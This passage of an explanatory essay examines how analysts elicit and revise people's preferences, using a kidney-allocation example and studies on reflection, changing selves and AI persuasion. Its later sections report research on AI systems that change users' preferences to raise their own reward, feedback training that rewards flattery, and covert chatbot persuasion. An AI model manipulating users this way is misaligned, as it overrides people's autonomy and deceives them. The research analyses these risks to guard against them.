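Account falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the agent has not accepted. Systematicity is higher when the theory has fewer principles and more implications. Faithfulness falls when the agent drops or denies one of her initial commitments, but not when she adds new ones. The three αs are weights that sum to 1.

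The agent first keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest score. Then she keeps the theory fixed and picks the best commitments. She alternates between these steps until neither changes anything. The process always ends, because no step lowers the score and the number of possible positions is finite.

Beisbart and colleagues use abstract sentences in their examples, but one example has the same structure as the nurse's problem. Suppose she is considering two principles, "treat whoever would gain the most life-years" and "treat whoever has waited longest", and has judged five pairs of patients.

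| Pair of patients | Life-years principle | Waiting principle | Her first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal waits, different gains | Larger gain | No verdict | Larger gain |
| First conflict between gain and wait | Larger gain | Longer wait | Larger gain |
| One patient has the larger gain and the longer wait | That patient | That patient | That patient |
| Second conflict between gain and wait | Larger gain | Longer wait | Longer wait |
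| Equal gains, different waits | No verdict | Longer wait | Longer wait |

With weights of 0.35 on account, 0.55 on systematicity and 0.1 on faithfulness, two positions tie for the highest score, and random choices along the way determine where she ends up. In one position, she adopts the life-years principle, changes her judgment of the second conflict, and no longer has a view about patients with equal gains. In the other, she adopts the waiting principle, changes her judgment of the first conflict, and no longer has a view about patients with equal waits.

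If she had favoured the larger gain in both conflicts, the life-years position would have been the single best one. Favouring the longer wait in both would have led to the waiting principle. So her answer to one close case can decide which principle she adopts. Participants in the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues gave their usual answer to contested pairs about 87% of the time. If the nurse is equally consistent, exactly one of her two answers will differ from usual on about 23% of days, and on those days reflection will lead her to adopt a principle because of that one changed answer.

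A real nurse would probably find a better solution. The rule "go by life-years, and use waiting time to break ties" fits four of her five judgments. The simulated agent cannot adopt this rule because it is not on the list of possible sentences, which the researchers fix at the start.

In 500 simulations with random starting commitments, 95% of agents reached a position with the highest possible score. In 75% of those, the theory implied exactly what the agent accepted. When the researchers varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. The method is precise enough to program, and it usually works on small problems. But the results also depend on the three αs. A large weight on faithfulness protects whatever the person first said, while a small one lets an elegant theory override it. Philosophers have not agreed on how to set these weights, so an analyst who uses this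 model to find the nurse's weight on life-years must choose them first.

### Helping people build a preference

Survey researchers reached a similar idea from the evidence on constructed preferences. In 1993, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic urged survey designers to work as architects, helping respondents construct their preferences, and in 1999 John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for this work. If a respondent had no preference before the interview, an analyst cannot check her answer against one, but can check how she reached it. For instance, she should have considered the main objectives and alternatives, understood the information and faced the trade-offs.

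An analyst who followed this advice would ask the nurse about the same trade-off in more than one way. Suppose she chooses the compromise policy C over policy A, but later says that a policy with no fairness would be as good as C if it scored 8 on life-years. The analyst points out that A has no fairness but scores 10, so by her second answer A is better than C. She might switch to A, or decide that even a score of 10 would not make up for having no fairness. If she says she doesn't know, the analyst should record a range.

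Such interviews take a skilled analyst hours. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) uses a language model as the interviewer instead. The system shows the user varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks her to criticise them. It then suggests which features she seems to be relying on, proposes others, and asks whether they matter to her. If this changes her mind, she goes through the examples again. Next, the system asks about the example it is least sure how to classify. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour on her behalf.

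In one study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for an agent that picks apples on land divided into four orchards. In another, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Each participant then labelled 50 new cases. The table shows how often each method predicted their labels. The apple figures are adjusted so that guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Apple picking | Self-driving car |
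|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with the person's criticisms only | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |

The dialogue helped in both studies and needed just four to six examples per person, although the car result comes from only nine people. But in the car study, a simple network trained on 30 labels did much better, so asking more questions can help more than reflecting on a few.

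The dialogue gave the model more information about each person, which would improve its predictions even if nobody's views had changed. Its gain over the simpler language model therefore does not show that the participants' preferences had become more settled. However, a third of the participants in the apple study did revise their earlier criticisms, and interviews linked changes in five people's definitions of respect to the alternatives the system had suggested.

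Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection. A suggestion can remind someone of a concern she had overlooked, but it can also give her a concern she didn't have before. Researchers could test for this by having the system suggest different features to each half of the participants. If the two groups then defined respect differently, the suggestions would have partly shaped their definitions.

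*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) proposes a similar process for the written principles that companies use to train language models. When a model that follows a principle produces a troubling reply, developers would consider revising the principle as well as correcting the model.

### When people see their own inconsistencies

The statistician Leonard Savage famously revised an inconsistent choice. In a version of the Allais paradox, a person draws one of 100 tickets. She chooses between the first two options below, then separately between the last two.

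| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people pick the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But the two choices differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and within each choice both options pay the same on those tickets. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people should ignore outcomes that the options share, so anyone who picks the safe option in the first choice should also pick it in the second. Savage had made the inconsistent choices himself. After setting out a similar problem this way, he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Maurice Allais, who devised the problem, thought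 the original choices were reasonable.

In 1974 Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. Participants made their choices, read an argument against them and chose again, and the violations of his axiom persisted. The study had only 29 participants, and the choices were hypothetical. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, ran a similar test on 147 people with real payments. Arguments for the axiom again failed to remove the violations.

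People seem more willing to revise their answers when they see them side by side. For *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some questions came in two forms that expected utility theory treats as equivalent, such as a gamble in two stages and the same gamble with the overall odds worked out. When a student's answers to the two forms differed, the computer showed both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way each time. The student could change either choice, both or neither. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

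Among those 237, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session, and circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. One kind of inconsistency, letting a choice depend on outcomes that were no longer possible, did not decline. Students may have thought such outcomes should matter.

The students might have revised their answers only because the question implied that they should. To check this, Benjamin and colleagues also let them revise pairs of answers that already agreed. Students revised only 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs. This rules out random changes, but the students may still have been trying to please the experimenter, since a student who wanted to look consistent would also have left matching answers alone.

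Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a better check for deference. They offered 110 people, mostly students, rules that could make choices for them, with money at stake. Six were standard axioms such as transitivity, and six were their opposites, including one that would choose C over A for someone who preferred A to B and B to C. Participants selected the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 11%.

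Participants then chose between lotteries. They broke the axioms they had selected more often (30% of the time) than those they had not selected (24%). The researchers showed them each conflict between their choices and a selected axiom, and let them change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or do neither. They also ran an online version with 500 people, which focused on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same way with a third.

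| Response to a conflict | Laboratory, standard axioms | Laboratory, opposite rules | Online, independence | Online, opposite of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| Other | 3% | 11% | 5% | 6% |

In the laboratory, participants changed their choices much more readily to follow a sensible rule than to follow its opposite, so deference explains only part of the result. But online participants revised their choices equally often to follow independence and to follow a rule that contradicts it. Those who selected the opposite rule tended to have understood the instructions less well, and independence is hard to grasp in the abstract. An analyst who asks people to reconsider should therefore occasionally include a bad rule. If a respondent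 also changes her answers to fit that rule, her other revisions are weak evidence of her preferences.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the absurd opposites had made the standard axioms look better than they are. They left the opposites out, called the remaining rules "choice assistants", and let all participants revisit their decisions, whether or not these conflicted. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms. For example, one lottery had slightly better overall odds than another, but had a 20% chance of paying nothing when the other would have paid €30. Someone who wanted to avoid regret might choose the other lottery.

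Among 237 students, about 70% of the axiom violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify were intentional, and 30% were mistakes. A violation counted as a mistake if the student came to endorse the axiom and changed their choices to fit it. It counted as intentional if the student still broke the axiom at the end and did not endorse it.

These definitions favour the intentional category. A student who had never endorsed the axiom could leave every answer alone and count as an intentional violator, but had to change at least one choice to count as having made a mistake. Students had kept their original view of the axiom in about 71% of the intentional cases. Among students who had endorsed the axiom at the start, both categories required a change. In that group, the intentional share ranged from 13% for the axiom that forbids choosing a lottery with plainly worse odds to 62.5%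 for one closely related to the sure-thing principle. People therefore seem to regard some violations as errors and to stand by others, depending on the axiom.

People gave up moral principles more readily than Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants gave up axioms. In *Concrete Over Abstract*, Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) asked 543 people online to endorse principles for comparing outcomes with different numbers of people (population ethics), and then to judge specific cases. For example, someone might endorse maximising total happiness, but deny that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. When a principle and a judgment conflicted, participants could withdraw the principle, change the judgment or leave the conflict in place. They withdrew principles significantly more often than they changed judgments.

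The difference may be that people care little about any particular lottery but have convictions about particular moral cases. Kidney allocation probably resembles population ethics in this respect. If the nurse says she believes in treating whoever would gain the most life-years, the authority should show her which patients would not get a kidney under that principle before building it into a model.

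### Do the revised answers last?

Reflection can make a person's answers perfectly consistent within a session without making them more stable from one session to the next. Suppose a respondent has a 65% chance of choosing life-years each time she answers, and she answers one question in two wordings. Her two answers will differ about 46% of the time. If she resolves every conflict by copying her first answer, her revised answers will always agree. But she will still settle on life-years only 65% of the time, and her revised answers from two different weeks will match only about 55% of the time, the same as without reflection.

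In the study by Benjamin and colleagues, the low rate of inconsistency at the end of the second session is therefore not evidence that revisions last, since the students had just reconsidered their choices again. A better test would compare their first answers in the second session with their final answers in the first. The researchers also estimated that the variance of response errors fell by 70% from the first choices to the last, about as much as averaging three or four independent answers would achieve. Some of that reduction could come from students copying one answer to match another. Average risk aversion showed no systematic change, so the procedure may not have been worth the extra hour or so for an analyst who needs only the average.

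The other experiments provide even less evidence. Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants revised their choices within a session of about an hour, and Blair and colleagues collected their labels straight after the dialogue. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which people who reflected on trade-offs stated more stable preferences. But nobody seems to have shown that a person who resolves a conflict between moral judgments will resolve it the same way a month later.

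Such a study would need three groups. The first would revise its answers after seeing where they conflicted, the second would answer the same questions again without seeing any conflicts, and the third would answer only once. A month later, all three would answer new questions about the same trade-off, without being reminded of their earlier answers. If reflection had settled the first group's preferences, its new answers should fit its earlier ones better than the other groups' do. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

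### Different starting points

Even lasting answers might depend on where reflection began. The simulated agent with two equally good positions shows how this can happen, and Rawls accepted that one person might have more than one equilibrium. In an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order and wording of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgments. The effect was no smaller when the philosophers were encouraged to reflect or had expertise on the topic.

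Defenders reply that wide reflection can include this psychological evidence. A nurse who learns that the order of the cases matters can go through them again in reverse. If she reaches the same principle, she has some reason to trust it. If she does not, she can borrow Thomas Scanlon's advice for disagreements between people, which is to find the step where the two lines of thought separated and ask which decision now seems better. If she finds both acceptable, the analyst should keep both sets of weights and leave open any comparison where the two sets give different rankings, as with other incomplete preferences.

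More reflection won't necessarily lead different people to agree either. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities in which every agent was certain to reach an equilibrium. The communities rarely converged on a small number of equilibria, even when the researchers restricted how agents could deliberate. A health authority that helped every respondent reflect would still have to decide how to combine their views.

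An equilibrium can also form around an arbitrary starting point. The two wine buyers who saw different numbers before their first offers both have coherent valuations, although one offers twice as much as the other. Narrow reflection would leave both valuations unchanged, because neither buyer has a conflict to resolve. In the formal model, the faithfulness criterion would even favour keeping their first offers. Richard Brandt made the general objection in 1979 that a person's confidence in her starting judgments is no reason to think them credible, and that making them coherent does not change this.

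Wide reflection can help the buyers because it lets them consider something that the first number did not influence. Each could ask what else the money would buy and whether she would rather have that than the wine. The nurse could check her view of waiting against evidence on how patients' health declines while they wait. This would correct a weight based on a false belief about waiting, but two nurses who know the same facts could still disagree about how much fairness matters.

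Peter Singer complains that a method which can absorb any evidence or argument is close to empty. Scanlon concedes much of this, but points out that people using the method still can't declare some judgments justified, or exclude others, before reflecting. This openness suits a philosopher who can reconsider indefinitely, but a health authority has to stop at some point, and when it stops can affect which weight it uses.

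## Which preference should count when preferences change?

Suppose the authority adopts policy A on Monday, when a respondent's weight on life-years is 0.65. By Friday her weight has fallen to 0.35, and policy B would suit her better. If each weight comes from 60 questions, she chose life-years 39 times on Monday and 21 times on Friday. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, so something about her or her circumstances has probably changed.

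On Monday, A is worth 6.5 points to her, the compromise C is worth 6, and B is worth 3.5. On Friday, A and B swap values. The authority could apply any of five rules.

| Rule | Policy | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her latest preference | B | On Friday she may have been tired, or someone may have misled her |
| Follow her earlier preference | A | She may have learned something since Monday |
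| Average the two | C | A mistaken answer counts as much as a considered one |
| Accept only rankings that hold on both days | None of the three | It often leaves the choice open |
| Follow what she endorses on reflection | Whichever she endorses | She may be unable to decide, or someone may steer her |

The latest preference usually counts because people are entitled to change their minds, but they sometimes ask others to ignore a later change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Obeying the second request would defeat the purpose of the first, but if the assistant kept obeying the first, Alice could never change her mind.

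With averaging, the respondent loses half a point on each day, whereas she would lose 3 points on Friday with A and 3 on Monday with B. C remains the best option unless the authority gives one day more than five-sixths of the total weight.

The result of the fourth rule depends on which policy is already in force. If it is policy D, which is worth 5 points at every weight, the authority can move to C, because she prefers C to D on both days. If it is A, the authority has to keep it, even though it is worth only 3.5 points to her on Friday, because nothing was better on Monday.

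### Weighing past and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends a form of averaging. A philosopher who had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, he knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self relies on its own beliefs about what is likely to happen, but it values each outcome by a weighted average:

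value of an outcome = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Each U is the value that one self places on the outcome, and the αs are the selves' shares, which sum to 1.

In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her better now. But if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her today. Suppose the conservation job is worth 8 to her now and later, while the police job is worth 4 now and 9 later. If her present self gets weight α and her future self gets 1 − α, the police job is worth 4α + 9(1 − α). She should take it only if α is below 0.2.

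A rule that follows the latest preference is little help to Aneri, because her choice will affect what she later prefers. It is no help to Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her current literary standards and regret not writing it, but writing it would raise her standards so much that she would regret having written it.

Pettigrew also rejects the common argument "I'll be glad I did it." After joining the police, Aneri might value that job at 9 and the conservation job at only 3, and be glad she turned the conservation job down. But both values come from the same future self. If she had taken the conservation job, a different future self would have valued it at 8, so the relevant comparison is 9 against 8.

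Pettigrew bases the shares on how closely the selves are connected, an approach he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A past self has a claim if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Shared memories, beliefs and values also strengthen the connection. The respondent's Monday and Friday selves share almost all their memories, so neither is likely to get more than five-sixths of the weight, and the authority would choose C. In a later summary, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew accepts that such duties to other selves do not determine the exact shares.

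His method, like the earlier averaging over two moods, needs a common scale for values. B would win here only if a point on Friday mattered more than five times as much as a point on Monday.

A harder problem is that the answer can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, adopting a child called Sophie is worth 2 to him and not adopting is worth 1, and he expects both values to stay the same. He then divides adoption into two outcomes, adopting an introverted Sophie and adopting an extroverted one. In five years he might be 75% sure that she is an extrovert, and might value the extroverted outcome at 6 and the introverted one at −10. Adoption would still be worth 2 to that future self (0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10). But Pettigrew's method combines the future self's values with his present beliefs, which give each outcome a 50% chance, so that self's value for adoption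 becomes −2. Over all his selves, the value of adoption falls from 2 to 0, which is less than the value of not adopting, so he should no longer adopt.

Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of a person's selves ever cares about. If on Friday the respondent starts to care about patients' ages, the authority should compare policies on those ages as well as on life-years and fairness.

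He expects that other factors matter too, but none of the connections he discusses depends on why a value changed. As it stands, the average could give a lot of weight to a value that someone acquired through deception.

### Protecting choices instead of preferences

The economist Robert Sugden avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences. The opportunity criterion he proposed in 2004 and developed in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) judges an arrangement by what it lets people choose, whether or not their choices are consistent. Sugden argues that a responsible person can treat all her choices as her own, including past ones she would not make today, so she has reason to want more options even if she can't predict how she will use them.

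This works well for private purchases. A shop can stock both tea and coffee, and a customer who changes her mind on Friday can buy the other one. The shop does not have to decide which of her preferences is the real one. But the health authority has to adopt one policy for everyone, and letting the respondent switch it each day would affect which patients get treated. At most, the authority could keep the decision easy to reverse and let people vote on it again.

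The criterion also works poorly for people who want fewer options. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can make an irrevocable promise to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to promise now because he expects that after he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Protecting his later options would mean denying him the commitment he wants now. Keeping all of someone's options open also doesn't protect them from manipulation, since a company could change what a customer wants without removing any products from sale.

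### What makes a change legitimate

The authority has a reason to prefer Friday's answer if, since Monday, the respondent has learned relevant facts, met some of the waiting patients or heard a good argument for giving them priority. It has a reason to prefer Monday's if she was exhausted on Friday or if a campaign group had given her false figures.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. People may not notice which one is happening to them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The conversations changed average belief substantially in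 both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it.

A respondent's confidence in her new view is therefore weak evidence that she reached it legitimately. But Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, which suggests a test. If the authority suspects false figures, it can correct them and ask again, and if it suspects fatigue, it can ask again after she has rested. If her weight returns to 0.65, the suspected cause probably explains the change. If it stays at 0.35, there is more reason to count the new preference. The test is less useful when the suspected cause is an experience, such as a week on a ward, because the authority can't undo it.

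Without such a test, we cannot tell from her choices why she changed. Even the four groups in the 2025 kidney study differ in how stable people's preferences were, not in whether people had good reason to change them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about someone who puts career before relationships, a choice that could reflect either ambition or social pressure.

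Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would record why people hold their values and how those values support one another. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical. Such models would also need people to give reliable reasons for their values, but in Wu's experiment people readily explained choices they had not made.

### When the system changes the person

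So far, the authority has only asked questions. An AI system that talks to someone every day can also change her preferences, and doing so may raise the score the system is trained to maximise. Suppose the authority's software is trained to maximise the respondent's satisfaction with the chosen policy. At a weight of 0.65, the best policy it can offer is A, which is worth 6.5 points. If it raised her weight to 0.95, A would be worth 9.5 points, a gain of 3 with no improvement in the policy.

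Carroll and colleagues model this situation. In standard reinforcement learning, a system takes actions that change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's current state of mind, θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same person can then score the same action differently at different times, and the designer has to decide which scores count.

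In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, he rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing totals 30. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at each step will therefore convert him, even though he objected at the start.

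The paper compares eight targets a designer might choose. The table assumes that Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist and that the system acts for at least three steps, except under the myopic target.

| Target | Whose scores count | What the system does to Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Ignores earlier objections |
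| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Leaves him alone | Often allows almost no action |
| Myopic | The person now, for one step | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm |
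| Privileged | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Requires a moral judgment |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every state of mind the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Ignoring later preferences doesn't always stop a system from influencing people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because a system that ignores the trust users lose later will show them clickbait. But looking further ahead gives the system more time to benefit from changing their preferences.

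Carroll and colleagues conclude that each target either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They constructed these examples to show that each target can fail, so the examples don't show how often it would fail in practice. They also argue that common training methods resemble the targets that permit influence. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time target. Training language models on human feedback resembles the final one, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or false confidence may already have swayed them.

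A second example shows why a better formula would not be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Her scores and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only these numbers must treat them alike.

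### Setting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes governing how a person's preferences change instead of picking one preference to satisfy. Its model separates her beliefs from her preferences, and what the AI system does from how its designers frame the options. The system tries to improve her wellbeing within five constraints.

| Constraint | Requirement |
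|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values |
| Reflective endorsement | Limit how much she would object to the outcome at the end |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast the system shifts her preferences |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid increasing the expected error in factual beliefs that shape her preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her future options open when it is unclear what she wants |

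The epistemic integrity constraint addresses the problem with Bob and Diana. If the conspiracy theories are false, the system would violate the constraint by converting Bob, but it could nudge Diana without giving her any false beliefs. The constraint would not settle cases where a moral argument caused a change from 0.65 to 0.35, because Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors.

For bounded influence, they compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline:

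shift at time t = distance(expected preference with the system, expected preference under the baseline)

One limit applies to the shift at each step and another to the total shift over time. But a small shift can have large consequences. Moving the respondent's weight from 0.65 to 0.59 changes the best policy from A to C, while moving it from 0.95 to 0.65 leaves the best policy at A. The formula also compares expected preferences, so it would measure no shift if a system were equally likely to push her weight up or down by 0.3.

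A system can also easily satisfy reflective endorsement in the wrong way, because the person judges the outcome by her final preferences, which the system may have shaped. Bob, for example, would approve of his conversion. The other constraints might prevent this, but Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose. They suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an AI tutor, and concede that comparing a system against no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence.

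Enforcing the limits would also be difficult. When an analyst estimates a weight from 60 answers on each of two days, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, so a regulator could not tell from one person's answers whether a system had respected a limit of 0.05.

### How large is the influence?

Influence is easier to measure in a large study with a randomly chosen comparison group. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used a normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

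| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Covert persuasion had an effect barely distinguishable from zero. One reason is that the subject rarely came up, and 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest openings, and were no more persuaded. Covert persuasion also made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

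The large effect of the open conversation fits the finding in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than world championship debaters did, mainly by supplying more information more quickly. But Velez and colleagues measured the effect immediately after the conversation, so some of the 21 points may have faded within days.

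In the authority's case, suppose that people's weights on life-years have a standard deviation of 0.15. Covert persuasion of this strength would move the average weight by about 0.005, and one open conversation would move it by about 0.054. Neither would move a respondent's weight from 0.65 to 0.35, but the conversation would be just enough to lower it below 0.6, where C replaces A.

The experiment may understate how far a determined company could shift people's opinions. Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. The experiment may also overstate the effect, because they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily and paid people to use the chatbot. It also doesn't test the danger that Carroll and colleagues describe, in which nobody asks for persuasion but training rewards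 a model for changing users in profitable ways.

An authority could check its own software in a similar way by randomly assigning some respondents to a version that only asks questions. It would have to compare more than the average weight. The covert chatbot argued both supporters and opponents out of their views, so a simple average of support would have hidden much of its effect. Velez and colleagues could detect the effect because they knew which way the chatbot had pushed each person.
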